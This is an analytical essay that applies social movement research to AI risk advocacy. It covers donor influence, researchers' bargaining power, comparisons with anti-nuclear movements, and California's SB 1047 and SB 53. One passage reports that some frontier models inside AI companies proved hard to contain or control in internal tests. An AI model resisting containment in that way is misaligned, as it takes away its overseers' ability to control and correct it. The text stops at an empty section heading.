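Jenkins and Eckert also found that funders mostly chose the more moderate organisations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, which they called *channelling*. Funders can do this without telling anyone what to do, because if only moderate groups can hire staff, the movement looks more moderate to the public even if nobody's opinions change. But some funders knowingly gave to militant groups, apparently to help them, and the money did not seem to distract the wider movement from its more militant Black power agenda.

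Early in the twentieth century, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) campaigned against lynching and mob violence, but its funders used their financial leverage to move it towards education. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Francis calls this process *movement capture*. The main donor was the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, so capture does not require a conservative patron. The NAACP's work on education eventually led to a major victory, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The donors may have had good judgement, but nobody had asked the people in danger of being lynched whether they accepted the change in priorities.

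When the Ford Foundation began funding civil rights groups in the late 1960s, it gave to dozens, but by far the largest grants went to the National Urban League and the NAACP. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes a programme officer who favoured "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street".

### Who pays for AI risk advocacy

AI risk advocacy began with a few wealthy donors, and that has shaped it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe an elite-led project that developed alongside its donors, unlike the mass movements on climate change and animal welfare. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of its earliest organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, but in 2005 it shifted its focus to the dangers of the technology.

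Today's groups differ greatly in funding. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, by Fournes's account. PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total between 2023 and mid-2026, or under $200,000 in an average year, not counting PauseAI US. The institute's advertising campaign of March 2026 alone cost more than thirteen times that total. Fournes puts ControlAI's operating budget at about ten times PauseAI's. He had an interest in making his own organisation look neglected, but the ranking would hold even if his figures were somewhat off. All these groups have far less money than the companies they want to restrain, which also spend heavily on politics.

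PauseAI told donors that $300,000 a year would keep its executive team running. About $1 million would pay for an operations director, a policy director, a fundraiser and two regional organisers, and about $3.5 million for five regional organisers and the organisation's first paid campaigns. The fundraiser was meant to keep PauseAI from ever again being "one grant away from closing". Soon afterwards Fournes announced a donation that he expected to extend its funds by two months, to about December 2026. If the money ran out, he planned to return PauseAI to being run by volunteers.

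The Future of Life Institute also owes its wealth to very few people, but it is far more secure than PauseAI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. Because the institute already has the money, Buterin cannot threaten to withhold it. PauseAI's donors can decline to renew, so it has more reason to worry about what they think of its next protest.

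Civil rights funders preferred moderate organisations. AI donors may also be steering advocates, though more towards moderate methods than moderate demands. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute ask for at least as much as PauseAI, which relies on volunteers and marches, but they have much more money. There are innocent explanations for this gap, since advertising costs more than marching and donors may sincerely think that protest does not work. A before-and-after comparison like Jenkins and Eckert's would help show whether donors are steering advocates, for example by checking whether groups that held more protests later lost or gained grants.

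Donors to AI risk advocacy can also have interests in AI development. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders, who wanted to build general AI, to Peter Thiel. Thiel was then the main donor to MIRI, which gave early warnings about superintelligence, and he became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that AI safety is nearly a monoculture, with a common vocabulary and ways of arguing taken from a small online community. This closeness helps people coordinate, but it may leave the movement with few members who know how to run a union branch or a congregation.

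Members who pay or volunteer can also change a group's direction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Volunteers could pull a group that relies on them towards issues such as jobs or data centres, just as donors could pull a group that relies on their money towards whatever they prefer to fund.

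### Expertise as a source of power

Scientists have a resource that money can't easily buy, because officials need them to explain what is going on. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term *epistemic community* for a network of professionals with "recognised expertise and competence in a particular domain". The members must also share beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence, values and a policy project. The shared project distinguishes them from a profession. One example from the literature is the group of American strategists and weapons scientists whose ideas about missile defence shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

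According to the political scientist Mai'a Cross, expert networks are persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent, and when the experts have access to decision-makers and good data, get involved early, and are more united than their rivals. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied these conditions to AI researchers, who met most of them between 2013 and 2019. More than 4,500 AI researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons, and the issue reached the United Nations, but they did not get a ban.

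Belfield expected the researchers' influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became more political. He also doubted that they would stay united, and on AI risk that doubt now looks well founded. Many researchers agree that superintelligence might be catastrophic, but some conclude that nobody should build it and others that careful people should build it first. In Haas's terms, they share many causal beliefs but not a policy project. This may be why the head of OpenAI signed the scientists' short statement on extinction risk, while no laboratory heeded the call for a pause.

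Belfield's second explanation for the activists' success was bargaining power. Workers have bargaining power if refusing to cooperate hurts their employer more than it hurts them. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised researchers to refuse to work with companies whose aims they disliked, because "There aren't enough researchers to go around". The best-known case of workers using this power is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract at Google. In April 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Soon after fifty researchers began a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST that year, it promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

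Belfield attributes this employee power to three features of the companies. They depended on highly skilled people who were hard to replace, they could not keep operating with only a few staff, and they sold to a public that read about their disputes. The shared culture of a small field, where most people went to the same conferences, made it easier to act together. However, few employees belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say.

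### Does that bargaining power survive in 2026?

AI now does much of the work that made those employees hard to replace. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79%) and least often at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

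The monitoring figure matters most for Belfield's argument because if the engineers walked out during a training run, the company would need someone to monitor the run, and agents can now do much of that. They still fail one time in five, which is too often to leave a very expensive run entirely to them. But Belfield's claim that a laboratory cannot manage with a skeleton crew is much weaker than it was in 2020, and it weakened noticeably over the seven months that OpenAI's data cover.

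AI agents have probably affected employees' bargaining power unevenly. An engineer who mostly writes routine code has less leverage when threatening to leave, while a senior researcher who decides what the agents should try next may have more, because each such researcher now directs a larger share of the work. If so, bargaining power has passed from thousands of employees to a much smaller number, and an open letter with 3,000 names would worry management less than the resignation of ten of these researchers. No large strike at a leading laboratory has tested this.

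Employees' demand is also harder to win than it was in 2018. Google could drop Project Maven and keep selling everything else it made, whereas a halt to frontier training would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from doing its central work. Belfield suggested thinking of employees as *veto players*, people whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In 2018 the change was a closer partnership with the military, so a determined group of employees could block it by refusing. In 2026 the status quo is the race to build more powerful models. A veto does not help employees who want a pause, because they need other people to agree to a change.

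AI company employees keep one form of power that does not depend on their labour, which is knowledge of what the companies have built. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

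The report refers to "many" employees without giving a proportion. It is still valuable to campaigners, because outsiders could not examine unreleased models. The staff who spoke to Axios disagreed about the remedy, whereas the signatories at Google united behind a single demand. Automation could also weaken employees' power. If a laboratory needs fewer people to train a model, fewer people will know enough about it to raise the alarm.

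### The atomic scientists and ACT UP

The physicists who built the atomic bomb are the usual precedent for experts who turn against their own work. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but the government used it that August. After the war, scientists formed a federation, lobbied against a bill they thought would leave atomic research under military control, and helped win the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control to a civilian commission. They had much less success restraining the weapons. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, and the new commission went on building bombs.

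In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They were among the people best qualified to give that advice. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue. The scientists' standing got them a hearing and was enough to change who ran atomic research at home, but not to win an argument about falling behind a rival. AI researchers who ask for a pause face the same argument, and unlike the physicists after 1945, they are also asking private companies to give up revenue.

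The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) shows that people can acquire expert standing without starting as scientists. Activists founded the group in New York in 1987 to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Some members, many of them ill, taught themselves virology and the statistics of drug trials. By the early 1990s AIDS activists sat on committees of the federal programme that ran the trials.

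The sociologist Steven Epstein studied how AIDS activists earned credibility with medical researchers. They learned the researchers' vocabulary and took sides in their existing disputes. For example, many trials excluded patients who were taking other drugs, to isolate the effect of the drug being tested. Activists replied that such trials revealed little about real patients, and that desperate people would lie about what they were taking to get in. Some statisticians had been making the first point for years, so the activists had allies inside the profession.

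ACT UP also had leverage that AI campaigners lack. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and both sides wanted drugs that worked. AI laboratories can train models without PauseAI's members, and the two sides want different outcomes. Expertise also contributed to a split within ACT UP. In 1992 several of its treatment specialists left to form a separate organisation after other members became suspicious of how close they were to government scientists.

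Lay AI campaigners have gained standing mostly with legislators. PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and it persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for limits on AI. PauseAI Australia's director, a maths teacher with no political connections, reported that emailing and meeting politicians was slowly changing some minds. A legislator who knows little about AI will learn something from a well-prepared volunteer, but a researcher at Anthropic is much less likely to. Campaigners who want to influence how laboratories test their models would therefore need something closer to ACT UP's years of technical study.

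### Do safety researchers lend the companies credibility?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) listed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, among the signatories. By 24 November the center counted more than 1,000 signatures.

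The list of signatories is harder to interpret because it ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development. An accelerationist might sign because they think Anthropic is hypocritical, not because they think it is dangerous. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic's reputation for safety has become contested, but weaker evidence that the signatories agree on what the company should do.

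Critics say that people worried about AI risk who took jobs at AI labs gave the companies a moral resource as well as their labour. A company that employs well-known people with these worries can tell legislators and recruits that such people are in charge, which helps it grow. Campos and Schiff treat the tension between building advanced AI and making it safe as one of the movement's basic structural problems.

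Defenders of working inside AI companies reply that the companies would carry on anyway, with fewer people inside to object. They can add that insiders such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger make better witnesses. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

The strength of this reply depends on how replaceable the insiders are, which was also the issue in Belfield's question about bargaining power. If a safety researcher is hard to replace, her presence changes what the company does, and she gains leverage by threatening to leave. If AI agents or other recruits could do her work nearly as well, her staying changes little inside the company but still reassures outsiders. The reply therefore weakens as AI takes over more research, except for the few employees with the authority to stop a release. Outsiders would have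 more reason to accept it if a company published a case in which its safety staff stopped something its executives wanted to do.

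## Political opportunity: what the anti-nuclear movements show

A movement with many members and expert support can still achieve almost nothing. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb scored 18 countries for mass protest and local resistance to nuclear power, and found that the French and West German movements were the strongest in the rich democracies between 1975 and 1986. West Germany dropped about a third of the reactors it had planned or started, while France dropped hardly any. Researchers usually explain such contrasts by differences in political opportunity.

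### The parts of political opportunity

Institutions are open when outsiders have several places to press their demands, such as regional governments, a second chamber of parliament or referendums that citizens can call. Alignments are the loyalties that tie groups of voters to parties. When these loyalties are stable, a government can often ignore protesters, but when they shift, it may make concessions to avoid losing the next election. Elites are divided when party leaders, officials and business leaders disagree about the issue. Allies in office share the movement's goals and can propose or block decisions. The last part is the state's capacity to carry out the policies it chooses.

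Whether a feature of a political system helps a movement depends on what the movement demands. People who want to stop a reactor benefit when the state struggles to get things built and when courts or regional ministries can hold up a permit, but people who want a new law need many of those same bodies to agree. A campaign to ban superintelligence needs a new law, which limits what it can learn from the anti-nuclear movement's successes in blocking construction.

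### Kitschelt's four countries

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements had similar aims and faced similar alliances of industry and officials, so he looked to the state to explain why they fared so differently.

Kitschelt first asked how easily outsiders could get a demand into policymaking. Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, lists the criteria for this openness. A state was open if many parties and groups voiced demands, parliament was independent of the government, interest groups competed freely instead of bargaining through official channels, and there were workable ways to build a majority around a new demand. Kitschelt then asked how well the state could carry out its decisions. A strong state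 had a centralised administration, firm government control of the economy, and courts with little independence.

He predicted that open states would draw movements into lobbying, elections and lawsuits, while closed states would push them into confrontation. Movements would win many new policies only where the state was both open and strong, because a weak state cannot carry out reforms. Where the state shut them out, they would try to change the political system itself, for instance by founding a party.

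The table compares Kitschelt's predictions with two results. The delays are his averages, as of 1984, for reactors due between 1976 and 1980. The last row gives Kolb's estimate of the share of each country's reactor programme that had been dropped by 1986.

| | Sweden | United States | West Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outsiders | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Capacity to carry out policy | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
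| Predicted tactics | Work within the system | Work within the system | Confrontation | Confrontation |
| Predicted gains in access | Much | Much | Little | Little |
| Predicted change in policy | Much | Little | Little | Little |
| Predicted pressure to change the system | Little | Little | Much | Much |
| Average delay | 26 months | 86 months | 56 months | 16 months |
| Programme dropped | 7.6% | 40% | 34% | 0% |

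Kitschelt's theory fits the delays well, since the two weak states took far longer to finish their reactors, but it predicts policy change badly. Sweden should have changed course most, but it dropped only about one reactor in thirteen, while the United States dropped 40%. Late or cancelled reactors can be counted as a stalemate rather than a new policy, but a stalemate suited campaigners who wanted to stop reactors. The theory also rests on only one country for each combination of open or closed and strong or weak.

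### What happened in each country

French opponents of nuclear power had few ways to stop a plant. France had no atomic energy law, so courts could usually rule only on whether officials had followed procedure. Opponents sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time. In July 1977 at least 40,000 people demonstrated against a reactor at Malville. The protest turned into a violent clash with police, and the movement never fully recovered. The Socialists, the party closest to the movement, could not agree on nuclear power and mostly argued about who should profit from it.

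In 1981 France's new Socialist government cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany but kept building elsewhere. Kolb scores France at zero despite the cancellation, so his figures involve some judgement. Later governments closed the Malville reactor and, in 2020, the two reactors at Fessenheim. In 2023 parliament abandoned a target for cutting nuclear power's share of electricity, and a new reactor at Flamanville began supplying power in December 2024.

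West German opponents had more opportunities to influence nuclear policy. They occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl for most of 1975. German law required plants to be as safe as science and technology allowed, so judges could examine safety itself. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four sites. In the Brokdorf case, the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. Both governing parties were divided over nuclear power by then, and officials issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

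The lawsuits mostly caused delays. When Kitschelt wrote, no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence, and Kolb found only one German plant that litigation eventually closed. The German movement gained more from the Greens, the party its activists founded. French ecologists won similar shares of the vote at first, but under Germany's proportional system even 2% for the Greens could change the outcome of an election. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998 and helped pass a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Another government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. The West German case fits Kitschelt's expectation that movements shut out of the political system would try to change it.

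Opponents of nuclear power in Sweden got a sympathetic prime minister in 1976 and a referendum in 1980, after which parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010. The country still completed its programme of twelve reactors. In 2010 parliament allowed replacements for old reactors. Six of the twelve had closed by the end of 2020, but in 2023 parliament changed its energy goals to accommodate new reactors.

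American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, except two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened years late, in 2023 and 2024.

Which movement did best therefore depends on the year. By Kolb's measure, the American movement did best in 1986. By 2023 the German movement had won outright, while France and Sweden were planning more reactors. The four constitutions changed little in that time, so they cannot explain the reversals. Party positions changed much faster, sometimes after an accident.

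### A test on 18 countries

Kolb, who worked at a German foundation that supports protest movements, wanted a sample large enough to separate the parts of political opportunity. He calculated how closely each one correlated with the share of reactors dropped, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rank countries identically. Conflict between and within political parties had the highest correlation, at 0.63, followed by public hostility to nuclear power at 0.57. The correlation for the movement's own strength was only 0.34, which could be due to chance. The French movement scored 8 out of 8 for strength but, by his count, stopped no reactors, while the Dutch movement scored 3 and stopped 60% of the programme.

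Across Kolb's 18 countries, open institutions seemed not to matter, with a figure of 0.11. The figure rose to 0.51 when Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which were only planning their first reactors when their movements formed and all gave up nuclear power entirely. Kolb argues that a government that has spent little can drop an unpopular plan, while one that already has reactors will defend them, so its opponents must obstruct the programme through whatever courts and regional bodies the constitution provides.

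The correlations do not show whether party conflict came first, because Kolb rated it over the same years in which countries were dropping reactors. Some politicians may have turned against programmes that were already in trouble. Protest may also have caused the party conflict, as he thinks it did in West Germany. If so, the movements mattered more than 0.34 suggests.

### Can the concept explain anything after the fact?

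Kitschelt classified Sweden as open and West Germany as closed, but on Kolb's index of openness, which runs from 0 to 12, Sweden scores 2 and West Germany 8. They disagree partly because they define openness differently. Kolb counts federalism and strong courts as openness, whereas Kitschelt treated decentralised administration and independent courts as limits on the state's capacity. Even so, someone who already knows that the German movement stopped more reactors can choose whichever classification fits that outcome.

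Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, turned this kind of worry into a dilemma. If "political opportunity" covers everything that helps people act together, then the claim that movements arise when they have opportunities is true by definition. If it covers a short list, the claim can be tested, but the list fails to explain many movements. The sociologist Doug McAdam proposed four items: open institutions, unstable elite alignments, elite allies and the state's capacity and willingness to repress. Other contributors to the book where McAdam proposed them had to add more to explain their own cases. In Goodwin and Jasper's most extreme example, a study of the American movement against intervention in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the protesters objected to his policies there.

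They also complained that researchers treat choices as fixed structures. For example, the American government has far more power to repress people than it had a century ago, but it is less likely to send troops to massacre strikers.

Goodwin and Jasper mainly discussed why movements start. The problem is at least as serious when explaining why they win, because after any victory a historian can find a divided party or a friendly minister and call it the political opportunity.

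Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, responded by choosing measures that anyone can count. For the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985, these included the president's party, the number of close congressional races and the share of black citizens registered to vote. Meyer and Minkoff tested them against the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organisations and the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights.

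The commission's budget was larger after the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s and in years with more protest. It was also about $1.2 million a year larger under Democratic presidents, against an average of $7.8 million (in 1982 dollars). Close races and turnover in Congress made no detectable difference. Protests fell when the budget rose, and each additional black member of Congress was associated with about 15% fewer protests, although both changes look like political openings. Meyer had earlier found that American campaigns against nuclear weapons attract the most support when government policy is most hostile and they are least likely to change it. He and Minkoff therefore want researchers to specify "political opportunity for what", and Ramos (2008), who studied Aboriginal protest in Canada, wants them to specify "for whom" as well.

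This partly answers the objection. The claim that Democratic presidents spend more on civil rights could have turned out false, so it is not true by definition. But Meyer and Minkoff already knew the outcomes when they chose their measures, and they tested many of them on 31 years of data. A harder test would be to choose the measures before a campaign's outcome is known.

### Did protest or cost stop American reactors?

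Political opportunities, however well measured, cannot explain the result if the movement had no part in it. A rival account attributes the American halt in nuclear expansion to economics. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had forecast, so they no longer needed many of the reactors they had ordered. Construction costs rose sharply at the same time, and companies abandoned some reactors half built. Elizabeth Nichols argued in 1987 that utilities acted mainly for economic reasons.

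Kolb agrees that they did, but argues that opponents helped raise the costs. Lawsuits slowed construction, and public pressure contributed to stricter safety rules. These doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work. A West German study from 1981 estimated that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, but would have cost 6.1 without court delays and changes in safety requirements.

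Regulators might have tightened the rules anyway as engineers found faults, so protesters cannot take credit for all of that increase. But demand slowed in France too, and France kept building. That counts against a purely economic explanation, although France's state-owned utility could carry the debt more easily than private American companies could. Kitschelt rejected another economic explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when they lack a strong domestic energy industry. Like France, West Germany and Sweden had comparatively weak energy industries, but they retreated from their nuclear plans.

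When protests and reactor cancellations rise together, it is easy to overestimate the protests' effect, because cancellations can also lead to more protest. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that anti-nuclear protest in the United States increased after a company cancelled a reactor, because the victory emboldened activists. Protest probably also made reactors more expensive there, because the country's institutions allowed it to, and weak demand then made the extra cost hard to bear. Nobody has convincingly measured how much protest and weak demand each contributed to the cancellations.

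### Protest with public opinion and allies

If protest works by adding to other pressures, its effect should be larger when those pressures are already present. The sociologist Jon Agnone tested this on American environmental law. University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes an early version of his study, which covered 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. Public opinion alone had little effect on whether such bills passed, but politicians responded to it when protests drew their attention to the environment. Democrats introduced nearly 80% of the bills, and the great majority passed in election years.

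According to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, Agnone's published study (2007) used *New York Times* data and extended the period to 1998. He estimated that each additional protest in a year raised the number of pro-environmental laws by about 1.2%. Congress had passed eleven or twelve a year in the earlier data, so ten more protests would correspond to one or two more laws. He also found that protest and favourable opinion had a larger effect together than separately, which he called amplification.

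The Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which pays for disruptive climate protest, cites this finding in its review of the research. The finding is weaker evidence for protest on behalf of unpopular causes, because protest can only amplify opinion that is already favourable. Agnone also counted all laws equally, so a minor law counts as much as the Clean Air Act. Giugni, who measured spending, found less robust evidence of the same pattern for the ecology movement.

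Activities other than protest also mattered. *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010) found that every kind of movement activity, especially the growth of national organisations, influenced Congress's attention to environmental issues between 1961 and 1990. Petrow treated liberal movements as a single group and found that they influenced public opinion and congressional voting more when there were more Democrats.

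Edwin Amenta's political mediation argument is one explanation for such patterns. Movements rarely make policy themselves, so they need politicians and officials who see some benefit in helping. How much pressure a movement must apply depends on who those people are. Where allies govern and a capable agency handles the issue, the movement may only need to show that it has many supporters. Where politicians are unsympathetic, it has to threaten their jobs, for example by endorsing their opponents. If both politicians and officials are hostile, even a large movement may get nothing.

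Amenta developed the argument from the Townsend Plan's pension campaign of 1934 to 1950. The later review by Amenta and colleagues is consistent with it, finding that the size of a movement's effect nearly always depended on other factors. But a claim that effects depend on other factors is very easy to confirm unless the researcher names those factors in advance.

### Questions to ask before the result is known

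Anyone can answer the following questions about a specific demand, such as a named bill or permit. The answers are most useful if they are written down and dated before the decision.

1. Does the campaign want to block something or to win something new? Count the bodies that can say no. They help a campaign that wants to block, and hinder one that needs a law.
2. Where do the parties stand? Adapting Kolb's scale, score 0 if all of them oppose the campaign, 1 if only a minor party supports it, 2 if a major party accepts part of its case or attaches conditions, and 3 if a major party supports it fully.
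3. Which supporters of the demand can put it to a vote, sign it or withhold money? Name them.
4. Can a court rule on the substance of the dispute, or only on whether officials followed procedure?
5. If 2% of voters changed sides over this issue, could the government lose the next election?
6. Do polls show a majority for this particular demand, and did they do so before the protests began?
7. How much have governments and companies already spent on what the campaign wants to stop?
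8. If the campaign wins, who will carry out the decision, with what staff and budget, and who can delay it?

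## Political opportunity in AI lawmaking since 2023

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws meant to limit catastrophic risk from AI. Congress has debated several proposals without passing one, and the White House has preferred voluntary agreements. The eight questions help to explain this pattern, but it is easy to find answers that fit when the outcome is already known. California offers a harder test because the same senator took two bills on the same subject to the same governor, a year apart, and got opposite results.

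### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered developers of the largest AI models and the companies that supplied computing power to train them. The developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut their models down, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and hire outside auditors every year. Courts could also have held them liable for catastrophes. Encode, Economic Security California Action (an economic justice group) and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write it and lobbied for it.

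OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic offered cautious support. In August Wiener took some of the industry's advice and dropped a proposed state division for frontier (most advanced) models. The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate then approved the amended version 30 to 9, according to a legal summary by Bustamante. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

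The campaign needed a new law, so both chambers and the governor had to agree. Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, but the party was divided, and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi criticized the bill. The Legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with two-thirds of each chamber, but the bill's 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly were six short. Newsom could not run for governor again, so voters had no direct way to punish him. In the countries Kolb studied, divided parties were associated with more cancelled reactors. In California, a divided party hurt the campaign because the bill's opponents only had to stop the governor from signing.

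In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, regardless of their use. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the public might get "a false sense of security". He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave the state unusual power over the industry and much to lose.

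Newsom then set up a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take specific steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish safety plans and risk reports |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
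| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Positions of the large developers | Anthropic cautiously in favour; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Anthropic in favour; Meta called it a positive step; OpenAI did not publicly oppose it |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes most of the differences between SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster for researchers.

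Wiener's coalition grew as well. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the new bill. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, more than 20 technology and youth safety organisations wrote to Newsom in support, and their letter compared AI with the harm social media had done to children. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill, but the biggest developers no longer fought it in public.

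The state's institutions, governor and ruling party were the same for both bills, so they cannot explain the different results. Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill missed smaller models, does not explain them either. SB 53 also singles out very large models, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If smaller models had been his main worry, he should have vetoed both bills, though he could reply that the narrow scope matters less when the duties are lighter.

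The best explanation for Newsom signing SB 53 is that it required much less than SB 1047. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", for example by removing audits that would have started in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The working group also made the bill politically easier to sign, because it followed recommendations from Newsom's own experts. Comparing two bills cannot show which change mattered more.

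### The fight over preemption

SB 53 would have had little effect if Congress had barred states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have done so for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls this moratorium the top priority of large companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two of President Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it. The Senate's first version would have required states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funds not to regulate AI.

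This time the safety campaigners only needed to block a proposal, the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and they had many allies. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if every Democrat voted against the moratorium, four Republican defectors would be enough to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first made a deal with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. She then abandoned the deal and co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, which the Senate passed 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

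The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because senators who had wanted it, including Cruz, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed and it was clearly going to lose. The vote was mainly about issues other than catastrophic risk. The Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), and the leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, defended state laws on robocalls and self-driving cars. AI risk advocates kept their chance to pass state laws largely because people with other concerns opposed the moratorium, including right-wing populists with whom they rarely agree.

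Supporters of preemption tried again in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state's law by executive order, so he needed judges or Congress to do it. Lawsuits over AI laws are therefore more likely to help the industry than the campaigners, unlike the lawsuits over West German reactors.

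In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft under which states would give up their laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

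A Senate draft offered safety campaigners much more that September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The deal is probably worth taking for campaigners who trust the government to use that power, but those who expect an administration hostile to regulation to leave it unused would be giving up working state laws for very little. By the end of the month, News From The States, in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), expected Congress to pass nothing before the November elections except, possibly, a weak measure on electricity costs.

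### New York and Illinois

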